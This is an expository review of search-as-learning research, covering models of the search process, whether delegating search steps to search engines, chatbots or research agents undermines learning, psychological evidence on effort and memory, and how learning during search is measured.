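# Search as Learning, and Whether Automating the Steps of a Search Undermines Learning

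## What search as learning means and how a search is divided into steps

Search as learning is the study of searches that change, or are meant to change, what the searcher knows or can do. Its researchers come mainly from information retrieval (the branch of computer science behind search engines), psychology and education. They start from the observation that people use search engines both to get answers and to understand subjects, and that a system good at the first may be poor at the second.

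A student asked only to define osmosis can copy one sentence (water moves across a membrane that lets water through but holds back the dissolved substance) and stop. Explaining how osmosis differs from diffusion takes more work. The student probably knows already that in diffusion a substance spreads from where it is concentrated to where it is dilute, and now reads that in osmosis water flows towards the more concentrated solution. The two seem to conflict until the student sees that "concentrated" refers to the dissolved sugar or salt, and that water is scarcer on that side. Working this out may take several pages, a diagram and a second query. Urgo and Arguello (2025) make the same point with these two concepts in *Search as Learning*, a book-length review of the field. They say that to compare the two, a student has to recall the terms, explain each idea in their own words and apply both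 to real cases.

Both kinds of search are common. *Towards searching as a learning process* (Rieh, Collins-Thompson and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis in which human judges sorted search logs from Google, Yahoo and Bing by task. Searches for a specific fact made up 7.0% of sessions and averaged 3.2 queries and about 8 minutes. Searches to find out more about a topic made up 8.0% and averaged 6.8 queries and 13.5 minutes. The judges had to guess people's intentions from queries and clicks, and the logs predate chatbots, so the percentages are a poor guide to the present, though the difference in effort is easier to believe.

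That effort is now optional, because a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model that writes chatbot answers and AI search summaries, can produce the student's comparison in seconds. Researchers disagree about whether someone who relies on that comparison still learns, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a search consists of.

### The ideas behind the field

Retrieval systems of the early 1980s returned the documents whose wording was closest to the user's request. In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) argued that this approach was mistaken, because a document states what its author knows while a request is about what the user does not know, and there is little reason to expect the two to look alike. They described the user as being in an "anomalous state of knowledge", in which the person recognises that their knowledge is inadequate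 for some problem but cannot specify what would fix it. The student who finds osmosis backwards is in this position, because they are missing the idea that water has a concentration of its own and so cannot search for it.

In their design study, Belkin and colleagues judged that matching suited the needs of only two of thirty-five subjects. The judgement was intuitive and they had a rival system to propose, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Their proposal, now more than forty years old, was to relieve searchers of formulating their own question. Users would describe the problem they faced, and the system would work out from that description what was missing. Oddy had already built a program, THOMAS, that needed no query. It showed users documents and adjusted its model of their need based on their reactions.

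Brenda Dervin's sense-making theory, first set out in 1983, has a similar starting point. In *Models in information behaviour research*, Wilson lists its four elements: a situation, a gap between that situation and the one the person wants, a bridge across the gap, and an outcome. For the student, the bridge might be a diagram or a friend's explanation. Wilson regards the theory as a model of a method more than of an activity, because it has mainly been used to interview people, moment by moment, about what stopped them and what helped.

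*Information Search Process* (Kuhlthau, 2016) describes a six-stage model of search that includes the searcher's feelings. It summarises more than two decades of research that began with secondary school students and went on to library users and people at work. In Initiation, a person becomes aware of not knowing something and feels uneasy. In Selection, they settle on a general topic, and their mood often lifts briefly. In Exploration, they read around the topic, find information that does not fit together, and grow more confused. In Formulation, they arrive at a focus, a point of view on the topic, and regain confidence. In Collection, they gather material on that focus, and in Presentation, they explain or use what they have learned.

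Kuhlthau's unexpected finding was that information commonly increased people's uncertainty during Exploration, and some felt inclined to give up. Others tried to skip the stage, going straight from choosing a topic to collecting material on it. People with a simple question to answer do not usually pass through the stages. The studies are also descriptive. They show that confusion tends to come before clarity in demanding searches, but not that it produces clarity. People might therefore lose a great deal or nothing if a tool spared them the confusion.

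In 2006 the information scientist Gary Marchionini introduced the term "exploratory search" for longer searches. As Urgo and Arguello explain, he separated lookup (who, when and where questions) from learning and investigating (what, how and why questions). People searching to learn make repeated queries, use several kinds of media and compare much of what they find. Investigating takes longer, and searchers examine material more critically before accepting it.

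Most of this work is based on constructivism, a theory going back to the psychologist Jean Piaget, which holds that learners build knowledge by connecting new material to what they already know. Piaget distinguished two ways of doing so. In assimilation, the new material fits an existing idea, as when the student files osmosis under "things spreading out". In accommodation, it does not fit, and the learner has to revise the idea, as when the student works out that the rule applies separately to each substance's own concentration. Urgo and Arguello call this perspective central to the field, and criticise search engines for presenting results in isolation without helping learners connect them to prior knowledge.

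In constructivist theory, learning requires mental activity, but it does not obviously require learners to type the queries and open the pages themselves. A student can rebuild an idea while listening to a lecture, and perhaps while reading a chatbot's answer.

### How the field formed

These ideas circulated for decades before anyone treated searching to learn as a field of its own. In 2012, participants in SWIRL, a strategy workshop on information retrieval, named support for searching and learning as one of several emerging topics. The following year, a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, included a working group called "From Searching to Learning". A second Dagstuhl seminar, in 2017, was entirely about searching to learn.

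Collins-Thompson, Hansen and Hauff (2017), in *Search as Learning*, report on that second seminar, which brought together 26 researchers for three days. They complained that companies had engineered web search for lookup, although more than a quarter of web searches were complex. They set four themes for research: search as a human learning process, the measurement of learning during search, the influence of context, and the design of systems that promote learning. They attributed slow progress partly to a reliance on small laboratory studies and partly to researchers in different disciplines not knowing of one another's work. Eight years later, Urgo and Arguello still found that most studies covered a single search session.

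In their review, Rieh and colleagues argue that people learn during a search, by comparing and weighing sources, as well as afterwards from the material they find. They object to treating search as only a tool for delivering that material. They distinguish three modes of learning. Receptive learning means understanding and reproducing what a source contains, such as the definition of osmosis. Critical learning means evaluating ideas from several sources, for instance noticing that two websites explain osmosis differently and deciding which explanation holds up. Creative learning means producing something new, such as an experiment with potato slices and salt water. Rieh and colleagues claim that practice in receptive learning does not build critical or creative ability, however hard a student works at it.

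They offer this as a framework and did not test it. If they are right, whether automation harms learning depends on the kind of learning. A well-written chatbot reply could serve receptive learning well but still deprive the student of the comparing and weighing that critical learning consists of.

### The four steps

In *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (2024), Yang, Shin and colleagues draw on earlier models to divide a learning search into four steps: identifying a gap in one's knowledge, finding material, judging and selecting it, and synthesizing it. The student first notices that the direction of the water makes no sense and turns this into a question. The student then searches and browses, decides which pages to trust and which paragraphs are relevant to the question, and combines the material into an explanation that covers both processes.

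The older models divide a search differently. David Ellis, whose work Wilson also reviews, identified eight behaviours by studying how people looked for information. Chaining, for example, means following citations from one work to another, and monitoring means keeping up with new material. The table matches these models to the four steps only approximately, since neither Ellis nor Kuhlthau had those steps in mind.

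| Step | Label in Yang and colleagues | Stages in Kuhlthau | Behaviours in Ellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a gap | Query formulation | Initiation, Selection, part of Formulation | Starting (nearest match) |
| Finding material | Collection | Exploration, Collection | Browsing, chaining, monitoring |
| Judging and selecting | Selection | No separate stage; part of Exploration and Collection | Differentiating, extracting, verifying |
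| Synthesis | Organisation | Part of Formulation, Presentation | Ending (nearest match) |

Some of the terms can mislead. "Selection" means choosing a topic in Kuhlthau, but choosing among sources in Yang and colleagues. "Query formulation" is narrower than the step it labels, because a person can notice that something is wrong with their understanding well before they can put a query into words. This is the main idea behind the anomalous state of knowledge.

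The first and last entries in the Ellis column are weak matches because Ellis described how people handle sources and said much less about what they think before and after. Starting covers the first move in looking for information, such as asking a knowledgeable colleague, so it presupposes that the person has already noticed a gap in their knowledge. Ending is a last search to tie up loose ends. If constructivism is right, one would expect most of the learning to happen before and after people handle sources.

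Ellis and Kuhlthau also disagree about order. Wilson found strong similarities between their models, but noted that Kuhlthau proposes a sequence of stages, whereas Ellis held that the behaviours may come in different orders for different people, or for the same person at different times. The four steps are best understood as Ellis understood his behaviours, as kinds of work that people go back and forth between during a search.

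*The Search as Learning Spaceship* (von Hoyer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2022) gives the invented example of Louise, a 14-year-old who has to write a short essay on how thunderstorms and lightning form. She types "lighting" and "thunderstorms", and the search engine corrects the spelling. She rejects the first video, which is storm footage with dramatic music, and revises her query by adding "friction", a word she half remembers from a children's television programme. Now she gets explanations written for her age group. She watches two videos, takes notes, skips one text and opens another because the website's name sounds familiar.

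Judging a source has led Louise to improve her question, which has changed what she finds. Belkin and colleagues thought that a user's view of the problem would probably change with every exchange with the system. Such changes complicate any plan to automate one step and leave the others unchanged. If a tool had filtered out the useless video, Louise would have saved a minute, but she might have had no reason to think of friction.

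### From book to research agent

Delegation means letting a tool carry out a step that the searcher would otherwise do. Yang and colleagues place three tools on a scale of automation, with books representing no automation, web search engines partial automation, and chatbots full automation. The scale is useful, but its two ends are only approximate.

A student using a textbook has to find the right pages by hand. Yang and colleagues preserved this step in the digital textbooks they gave to students by switching off keyword search. But textbook readers delegate much of the later work of judging and synthesis to an expert. In a biology textbook, for example, the author has already decided what belongs in the chapter, left out what is doubtful, and arranged the rest so that diffusion comes before osmosis. Teachers have rarely objected to this delegation.

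A search engine takes over most of the finding. It also does some of the initial judging, since it ranks the results and few people look far down the list, and it helps with the first step when it corrects or completes a query. Von Hoyer and colleagues point out that the ranking reflects factors such as similarity to the query, popularity and advertising revenue, and typically not usefulness for learning. The searcher still has to open pages, compare them and work out what they show as a whole. Search engines that place an AI summary above the links take over some of this work too.

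A chatbot finds, selects and combines information in one go, and returns finished prose. The student still does the first step, noticing the gap and asking about it, and can choose to check the answer and follow up. "Fully automated" is therefore an overstatement, even for the experiment in which Yang and colleagues use the phrase, because their students wrote down their own questions and composed their own answers with every tool, including the chatbot.

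Research agents, which that study did not cover, fit the description better. A research agent is an AI system that plans a search, runs many queries, reads the results and writes a report with little human input. It also takes over part of the first step, because it can break a broad request such as "explain how substances cross cell membranes" into smaller questions by itself. The student supplies a topic and reads a report. The report may well answer the question about the direction of the water without the student having to ask it.

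Four years before ChatGPT appeared, Marchionini (2018), in *Search, sense making and learning*, already described search as becoming an automated process during learning. He argued that search strategies would still have to keep evolving for people to meet complex information needs.

A tool's place on the scale also depends on how people use it. A student who asks a chatbot to explain the difference between osmosis and diffusion delegates the synthesis, while one who asks for a hint may get a question back, such as "Which side has more water?", and still has to do the synthesis alone. Such hints are scaffolding, which is support that helps learners do a task themselves and that the teacher or tool withdraws as they improve. Scaffolding is associated with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", which is what a person can learn with guidance but not yet unaided.

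Urgo and Arguello say good scaffolding combines high support with high challenge. Learners who face high challenge with little support become anxious and are likely to fail, while those who get high support with little challenge are comfortable but do busy work and learn little. The second outcome is roughly what critics fear from chatbots. Withdrawing support also matters, because it lets learners find out what they can do without help. Computer-based tools mostly neglect this and keep giving everyone the same support. Urgo and Arguello therefore want designers to take over only the work that contributes nothing to learning, but this leaves open which work that is.

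Yang and colleagues surveyed 75 educators, mostly high school teachers, university professors and teaching assistants, about a student with limited time who needs to study an unfamiliar subject alone. When asked for the most effective source, 39 chose books, 27 chose Google and 9 chose ChatGPT. The educators also ranked the four steps by how important it was not to automate them. They ranked finding material as significantly less important to protect than each of the other three steps, but had no consensus on how to order those three.

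The survey respondents gave opinions, and the ranking question invited them to name steps that students should keep. More than a third had never used ChatGPT, although those who had also ranked it low. Still, most gave a more specific reason than general distrust of a new technology. Sixty-four of the 75 said that students must do certain parts of the search themselves, because only active and repeated practice develops the thinking skills involved.

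## Why the effort of searching might produce understanding, and why it might not

Yang and colleagues write that 85% of the educators opposed delegating any part of the learning process to an LLM. That figure appears to come from the same 64 people, who said only that certain parts must stay with the student. A teacher can believe that and still be happy for a chatbot to find the reading. Yang and colleagues also conclude that the educators considered only one step, finding material, suitable for automation, but the ranking doesn't support a claim that strong.

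The educators worried about accuracy, organisation and engagement. Fourteen distrusted what ChatGPT told people, and two argued that students should avoid automated tools until they know enough to spot errors. One educator complained that a chatbot gives information in isolated pieces, while a textbook leads from basic ideas to advanced ones, but two others thought ChatGPT organised information well. The most common worry was about engagement, because educators thought students need the practice. Just over half wanted a course to improve general thinking skills as well as subject knowledge, and two said that students learn to look for information through trial and error, by weighing sources and picking the relevant ones.

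Better chatbots could resolve the complaints about accuracy and organisation. The complaint about engagement would still apply to a chatbot that never made a mistake, and might become stronger, since nobody would have a reason to check its answers. Whether this complaint is justified depends on whether the effort of searching produces understanding. Psychologists have studied the link between effort and learning for decades, mostly in experiments without search engines.

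### Evidence that effort helps

People remember a word better after producing it than after reading it. Slamecka and Graf (1978) named this effect in *The Generation Effect* and showed it in five experiments. Students saw cards with either a complete pair of related words, such as "rapid" and "fast", or the first word and the initial of the second, "rapid" and "f". Either way, they said both words aloud. The clue allowed only one sensible answer, so the words were the same in both conditions and students couldn't improve their recall by choosing memorable ones.

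In the fifth experiment, 24 students went through 66 rhyming pairs five times, producing the second word in half of them and reading it in the rest. Students tested on the second words recalled 68% of those they had produced and 61% of those they had read. For the first words, which everyone had only read, recall was 53% in pairs where the student produced the second word and 51% in the other pairs. An earlier experiment, which tested recognition instead of recall, also found a benefit only for the word the student produced, although in the fifth the contrast between first and second words was not statistically reliable. If the benefit is that narrow, composing ten queries about osmosis may help a student remember the queries but not the information the search finds.

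The generation effect is well established. Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2018), in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, cite a meta-analysis of 86 studies with a moderate average effect size of 0.40. Its cause is less clear. Grudzien and Unsworth (2025), in *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*, measured effort by tracking people's pupils, which widen when they concentrate. In one experiment, 46 students recalled 59% of the words they had generated and 51% of those they had read, and their pupils widened more while generating. When the researchers pooled three experiments and adjusted for pupil size, the effect on memory shrank from 0.19 to 0.07 (partial eta squared, a measure of explained variation), so effort seems to account for some of it.

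Two other results from Grudzien and Unsworth are hard to reconcile with the view that effort is what improves memory. When one group generated all its words and another group read them, the generators worked harder by the pupil measure but remembered no more than the readers. When the researchers made some words harder to generate, students remembered the easy ones better, though lucky guessing on the test may explain that.

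Retrieval practice, or recalling material from memory, has stronger support. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 students read short passages about the sun and sea otters. Each student then reread one passage and wrote down everything they could remember of the other, with no feedback. Five minutes later, students remembered 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had recalled. After two days, they remembered 54% of the reread passage and 68% of the recalled one, and after a week, 42% and 56%. Extra exposure cannot explain the later advantage of recall, because rereading showed students the whole passage again, while they recalled only about 70% of the other.

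An ordinary search offers little retrieval practice, because the page stays open while the student takes notes. Students practise retrieval when they close their search tabs or a chatbot window and explain osmosis to a friend. The benefit comes from the recall, so it is not obvious that it matters who found the explanation.

The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow people down while they learn but help them remember or apply the material later. Examples include generation, retrieval and practising in varied settings. Roediger and Karpicke showed this pattern in a second experiment. They divided 180 students into three groups, gave each group four study or test periods, and asked everyone to predict how well they would remember the passage in a week.

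| Four periods | Average number of readings | Predicted memory (1 to 7) | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recall in one | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recall in three | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who read the passage fourteen times were the most confident and remembered the least a week later. People who choose a study method by how well it seems to be working would choose rereading. The same misjudgement could lead students to prefer a chatbot's explanation to working one out themselves, although this experiment cannot show that it does.

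Micki Chi and Ruth Wylie's 2014 ICAP framework defines engagement by what learners visibly do and divides it into four modes. Passive learners only read or listen. Active learners handle the material, for instance by underlining or copying it. Constructive learners produce something the material does not contain, such as an explanation in their own words. Interactive learners do this with a partner, each building on the other's contributions. Chi and Wylie predicted that people learn more in each mode than in the one before.

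Much of the work in a web search ranks low in ICAP. Scrolling through results and pasting paragraphs into a document are active at best. Reading a chatbot's reply is passive, but arguing with it is constructive, and perhaps interactive. ICAP therefore gives no general reason to prefer a search engine to a chatbot.

ICAP relies on inferring what people are thinking from what they are doing, and the inference can be wrong. In *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?*, Schindler and Richter (2025) ran seven experiments in which people either read short paragraphs from a psychology textbook or put their scrambled sentences back in order. They were studying the generation effect, not ICAP, but sorting sentences is plainly more active than reading them. Sorting never improved recall, and it made recall worse in four of the seven experiments. In the experiment with a week's delay,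 which had 142 participants, sorters recalled 25% of the ideas and readers recalled 34%.

That experiment limited the time for each paragraph, so the sorters may have felt rushed. In another experiment, which had no time limit, sorters spent about 24 minutes on the texts and readers under 10, but the two groups recalled practically the same amount (29% and 28%). The sorters did slightly better on a multiple-choice test, after adjustment for other differences between the groups. Some participants' comments suggest that they sorted by surface clues, such as the habit of putting examples last, and few mentioned thinking about how the ideas connected, which may explain why sorting helped so little. Earlier studies had found large benefits from the same task, often with the same few texts, so it remains unclear how much sorting helps.

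### The case for sparing learners the work

Psychologist John Sweller's cognitive load theory starts from the limits of working memory, where people hold whatever they are thinking about. Working memory can handle only a few new items at once and loses them quickly. Long-term memory has no comparable limit, and once people have stored something there, they can use it as a single item. In this theory, the purpose of teaching is to get knowledge into long-term memory without overloading working memory.

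The load on working memory depends on how many items a person has to consider together. Chen, Sweller and colleagues call this element interactivity. Learning the foreign word for "cat" involves one new element, since a student can learn it without thinking about any other word. Solving 2x + 5 = 3 involves a dozen or more for a beginner, who has to keep track of each symbol and how it relates to the others. For someone who knows algebra, the whole equation is one element. A long vocabulary list may be harder to learn than the equation, but that is because it has many words, not because the student has to consider them together.

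Some of the cognitive load comes from the subject itself. The rest, called extraneous load, comes from how people encounter the material. A student comparing osmosis with diffusion has to think about water, solute, membrane and two concentrations at once, and no tool can remove that load. Remembering which tab had the good diagram, ignoring advertisements and guessing what keyword a biologist would use are all extraneous. If cognitive load theory is right, that effort uses limited working memory that the student needs to understand the subject.

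The best-known evidence for cognitive load theory is the worked-example effect, in which beginners often learn more from studying a problem with its full solution than from solving it themselves. This seems to contradict the generation effect. Chen and colleagues describe experiments from 2015, by some of the same researchers, that produced both effects. Beginners remembered geometry formulas better when they had to generate them, but learned to use the formulas better from worked examples. More advanced students, who no longer found either task complicated, did better by generating.

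Retrieval practice has produced similar results. In another study that Chen and colleagues review, primary school children learned to read a bus timetable. Some studied one worked example after another, while others studied an example and then solved a problem. In two experiments, the children who only studied examples did better. In a third, with a test a week later, the groups did not differ.

Much of this evidence comes from cognitive load researchers themselves, and it depends on treating problem-solving and recall as the same sort of test, which they may not be. The students who read about sea otters could already recall 70% of the passage when they began to practise, while the children with the timetable may not yet have understood what they were practising. Perhaps retrieval helps once students have learned something to retrieve, and a good explanation helps more before then.

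In 2006, Paul Kirschner, Sweller and Richard Clark used the theory to argue against discovery learning and other teaching with minimal guidance. They argued that learning requires a change in long-term memory. Beginners who have to discover a solution use up working memory searching for it and have little left for storing anything, so they can work hard for a long time and learn almost nothing. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark concluded that teachers should explain and demonstrate fully until students know enough to guide themselves.

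Their argument was about searching for the solution to a problem, so applying it to web search is an extension, though a small one. A student with five pages open who does not know that "concentration" refers to the sugar is also trying out combinations and hoping that one works. Kuhlthau found that people commonly grow more confused while exploring a topic, and on this view much of that confusion is waste. A chatbot's explanation would then serve the same purpose as a worked example.

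Some educators in the survey drew the opposite conclusion and wanted to keep beginners away from automated tools. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because beginners have the most to gain from a clear explanation but are also the least able to notice when it is wrong. Which consideration matters more depends on how often the tool errs, so the answer can change as tools improve. The load argument also weakens as students learn, because ready-made explanations become redundant, and Chen and colleagues hold that redundant material interferes with learning. A tool that helps a student at first may therefore hinder the same student a couple of months later.

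### Offloading and the calculator

Cognitive offloading means using an external aid, such as a shopping list or calendar, to reduce the mental work of a task. Few people worry about these everyday uses. Adhikari (2026) argues in *Doom Researching* that offloading does harm only when it replaces work a person needs to do to learn or judge something. In 2015, Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone reported some direct evidence that offloading can help. People who had saved one computer file before studying another remembered the second file better, presumably because they had stopped trying to remember the first.

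Calculators are the most thoroughly studied case in education, and people often cite them as a precedent for LLMs, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has done. When calculators reached classrooms in the 1970s, some teachers feared that children would be unable to count once the batteries died. In *The calculator analogy*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) review four meta-analyses of the research that followed, which covered calculators and other computer tools in mathematics teaching. On average, the effects on learning were small to moderate and mostly positive, with no general loss of skill. Students also became more confident and enjoyed mathematics more.

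Gains were largest where teachers had designed the curriculum around the calculator, for example to explore concepts, and smaller where students used it for drills or to check results. Students who used calculators in both lessons and tests improved consistently, while those who used them only in lessons gained little but did not fall behind. This counts against the view that students lose something whenever a machine saves them work, because the second group had done less arithmetic by hand and could still manage without the calculator.

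Voinea and colleagues nevertheless think the comparison with calculators fails. They divide work with a tool into an input, a transformation and an output. When friends split a restaurant bill, a calculator handles only the transformation. Someone still has to know which numbers to add, why division is the right operation and whether the answer is plausible. An LLM can handle all three stages by reframing the question, working out the answer and explaining what it means. Its reply also looks finished, whereas a bare number leaves the user to decide what to do with it. A calculator can be trusted when given the right inputs, but an LLM may answer even a well-worded question with a fluent mistake.

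A search engine is more like a calculator in this respect than a chatbot or research agent is, and the calculator studies are a poor guide to what happens when a student hands over all the work. Those studies also took place in lessons, where a teacher decided what the calculator was for, while people searching alone have to decide for themselves what to use the search engine for. But Voinea and colleagues are describing what LLMs make easy, which doesn't show how many students actually hand over the whole chain of reasoning.

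### Memory, and mistaking access for knowledge

*The cost of saving*, a paper on how taking photos and screenshots impairs memory, traces worries about external memory to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will weaken memory and give people only the appearance of wisdom. The modern version dates from 2011, when Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments on what became known as the Google effect. They reported that people who expected to have later access to information remembered less of it, but remembered better where to find it. They also reported that hard trivia questions made people think of computers, as measured by a delay in naming the colour of computer-related words.

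The second result has not held up. *No conclusive evidence*, a replication study, found no convincing sign of the delay, and the Social Sciences Replication Project had already failed to reproduce it in 2018. The result about memory has held up better, but only conditionally. KQED, an American public broadcaster, describes a 2021 study from the University of California, Santa Cruz, in which participants first took a practice quiz using facts they had saved in a file, which taught them that they could rely on it. When the researchers then made the save feature fail, these participants remembered fewer of the facts than others who had not expected to see them again. People seem to stop memorising once they have learned from experience that a store is reliable, and most users of search engines and chatbots have had plenty of that experience.

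None of those experiments involved an actual web search, but five experiments in *Information without knowledge* (Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, 2021) compared searching for information with simply receiving it. According to KQED, the people who searched learned less, which is the opposite of what one would expect if working for an answer helped people learn it.

Searching can also make people overestimate what they know. In nine experiments from 2015, Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had some people search online for answers to questions such as how a zipper works, while others read the same answer without searching. The main result was that the searchers then rated their understanding of subjects unrelated to their searches higher than the readers did (World Economic Forum, *How the internet makes us feel smarter than we are*, 2015). The researchers attribute this to people confusing what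 they can look up with what they have in their heads.

Follow-up experiments ruled out simpler explanations. KQED describes one in which some people had to search for a particular web page and others went straight to it. Both groups read the same text, but the searchers still rated themselves higher. Their self-ratings were inflated even when the search had not produced a full answer. Medical Xpress (2015) reports that the inflation shrank or vanished when people received a link instead of searching, and when the later questions were about their own lives, which the internet could not help them answer.

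In the 2015 experiments, the people who overestimated their knowledge had searched for the information themselves, and giving them a link removed or reduced the effect. Delegating the search might therefore make people more realistic about what they know. Alternatively, asking a chatbot may feel just like searching and inflate confidence in the same way, and these experiments cannot settle which is true.

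Adhikari expects chatbots to make the illusion worse and offers a simple model to explain why. What people think they know increases when answers are fluent, novel or reassuring, and decreases when an answer exposes a gap. What they actually know increases only when they synthesize and recall material themselves, and decreases when they hand over work that would have taught them something. A long conversation with a chatbot can therefore widen the difference between the two. The model grew out of Adhikari's own experience of writing a thesis and has no data behind it, but it does fit the students who read a passage fourteen times and were so sure they would remember it. People who wrongly believe they understand something have no reason to ask the next question, so overconfidence can hinder learning from the very start of a search.

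### Three claims about effort

Arguments about automation and learning often mix up three claims that have different implications for search: that all effort produces learning, that only effort spent on the content to be learned does, and that the net effect of delegation depends on what people do with the time it saves.

The evidence suggests that students can work hard on a task and learn very little from it. The sentence-sorters worked for longer but recalled no more, and the searchers in the 2021 experiments learned less than people who received the information without searching. A tool may therefore be able to take over some steps of a search without reducing what the student learns.

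The claim about content fits the evidence better. It is consistent with the finding that people remember what they produce, and also with the bus timetable study, if the children were too busy struggling with the problem to think about how timetables work. But what counts as content depends on the goal. For a history student learning to use an archive, finding material is the content, and the educators who valued know-how about searching were making this point. The steps of a search also overlap, because people read as they look. Louise, the schoolgirl in the thunderstorm example, had to think about the causes of lightning to improve her query.

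The claim about time is compatible with the claim about content, but it also covers what students do with the time they save. A student might hand over a useful step and spend the time on something better, or hand over a useless step and do nothing with the time. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a student has an hour to understand osmosis, and each activity yields a fixed number of points of learning per minute. If a tool does the finding, the student spends the 20 minutes saved on further synthesis, which yields less per minute because the easiest connections are already made. If a tool does the synthesis, the student spends 5 minutes reading its explanation and 15 rereading earlier material.

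| Activity (invented numbers) | All steps by hand | Finding delegated | Synthesis delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a gap | 5 min × 0.6 = 3 | 5 min × 0.6 = 3 | 5 min × 0.6 = 3 |
| Finding material | 20 min × 0.1 = 2 | 0 | 20 min × 0.1 = 2 |
| Judging and selecting | 15 min × 0.4 = 6 | 15 min × 0.4 = 6 | 15 min × 0.4 = 6 |
| Synthesis | 20 min × 1.0 = 20 | 20 min × 1.0 = 20 | 0 |
| Further synthesis | 0 | 20 min × 0.5 = 10 | 0 |
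| Reading the tool's explanation | 0 | 0 | 5 min × 0.4 = 2 |
| Rereading | 0 | 0 | 15 min × 0.2 = 3 |
| **Total points in 60 minutes** | **31** | **39** | **16** |

Delegating the finding raises learning from 31 points to 39, and delegating the synthesis cuts it to 16. If the tool takes no time to use, delegating a step that takes *t* minutes and yields *r* points per minute changes learning by *t* × (*s* − *r*), where *s* is the points per minute the student gains from using the freed time on something else. For finding, that is 20 × (0.5 − 0.1), a gain of 8 points.

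Other uses of the time change the result. If the student delegates the finding and then stops 20 minutes early, the total is 29 points, slightly fewer than by hand, but in two-thirds of the time. A busy student might reasonably accept that. If the student delegates the synthesis but uses the last 15 minutes to explain osmosis from memory, at 1.2 points per minute, the total is back to 31. Adhikari describes a worse use of the time, in which people keep asking the chatbot for one more explanation or comparison and never put anything together themselves.

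The example treats the steps as independent, but a student who has not looked around may have less to work with later. If delegating the finding lowered the yield of the first 20 minutes of synthesis from 1.0 to 0.6, the whole gain would disappear. Better sources could just as well raise that yield. The rates also depend on when learning is measured. Based on Roediger and Karpicke's results, rereading would have a higher rate than recall five minutes after studying, but a much lower one after a week.

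## How learning from a search is measured

The points of learning in that example were invented. In a real study, researchers have to test people, and the choice of test can determine which tool appears better. In a 2021 experiment by Roy and colleagues, people searched with a highlighting tool or a note-taking tool, then summarised what they had learned. Highlighting led to summaries that covered more subtopics, and note-taking led to summaries with more facts. If the researchers had counted only facts, they would have recommended note-taking.

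*Learning assessments in search-as-learning* (Urgo and Arguello, 2022) describes this experiment and 39 other studies. Of the 40, 16 used summaries or other open-ended answers, 15 used multiple-choice questions and 12 asked people how much they thought they had learned. Some studies used more than one method. Urgo and Arguello argue that a study's results support advice only about the kind of learning it tested. For example, a study that asks people to list keywords after a search can show which system helps people recall keywords, but not much else.

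### Kinds of learning

Teachers had this problem long before search engines. Some used "know" to mean remembering a few facts and others to mean mastering a whole discipline, so in 1956 Benjamin Bloom published a taxonomy that gave them a common vocabulary. Researchers on search as learning mostly use a later revision by Lorin Anderson and David Krathwohl, which classifies a learning goal in two ways. The first is the kind of knowledge: factual, conceptual, procedural (how to do something) or metacognitive (knowledge about thinking, including one's own). The second is what the learner can do with that knowledge, divided into six mental processes from simple to complex. The table below shows them for conceptual knowledge.

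| Process | Example question about osmosis and diffusion |
|---|---|
| Remember | What is the definition of osmosis? |
| Understand | What is osmosis, in your own words? |
| Apply | Why does limp lettuce stiffen in water? |
| Analyse | How do osmosis and diffusion differ? |
| Evaluate | Which of the two better explains how perfume spreads through a room, and why? |
| Create | Write an exam question that would expose a misunderstanding of osmosis. |

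Researchers use the taxonomy to write search tasks, choosing a verb for the process and a noun for the kind of knowledge. For example, "Use the Heapsort algorithm to sort these numbers" combines applying with procedural knowledge. In their 2025 book, Urgo and Arguello mention a set of 24 such tasks, one for every combination of process and knowledge. Most studies vary only the process. When Urgo and colleagues varied both in 2020, the kind of knowledge affected how people searched much more than the process did, and conceptual tasks needed the most searching. Rieh and colleagues proposed three modes of learning that also fit the taxonomy. Receptive learning covers the first two processes, critical learning the next three, and creative learning the last.

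The cognitive level a question tests depends on what the person has already read. Asking how osmosis and diffusion differ tests analysis if the student has read about each separately, but the student can answer from memory if a chatbot has already supplied the comparison. An experiment comparing chatbots with search engines could therefore test different processes in the two groups, even if both answer the same question.

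Comparing learning gains across cognitive levels is also risky. *Understanding user search processes across varying cognitive levels* (2019) used a different test for each cognitive process, and people gained more on the "apply" task than on the "analyse" task. But they put events in order for the "apply" test and classified items for the "analyse" test, so the difference may come from the tests.

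### What each measure misses

Asking people how much they learned takes one question and no grading. In some studies the answers agree reasonably well with test scores, but in others they do not. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2017 that the people who did worst on a test overestimated their performance more than threefold. In four search studies, researchers asked people to define any term they said they knew well. After grading a sample of the definitions, the researchers trusted the ratings enough to use them as their main measure. Even so, self-ratings are a poor way to compare tools, because searching inflated people's ratings in experiments by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, and a chatbot might inflate them by a different amount.

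Multiple-choice tests are quick to grade, but people can guess, and the questions cover only what the researchers thought to ask. Taking a test before the search can also change how people search. Gadiraju and colleagues noticed in 2018 that people increasingly used words from the pre-test in their queries. People had learned from the pre-test what they did not know, so they had less of the first step to do themselves. In 2019 von Hoyer, Pardi and colleagues gave the pre-test a week before the search to weaken this effect.

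Good multiple-choice questions are hard to write because the wrong answers should reflect mistakes that learners really make. Urgo and Arguello recommend starting from a test that experts have already validated and designing the search task around it. They did this with the Osmosis and Diffusion Conceptual Assessment, which has 18 questions in nine pairs. One question in each pair asks what is true and the other asks why. Researchers can choose to give credit only when both answers are right, so lucky guesses earn credit less often.

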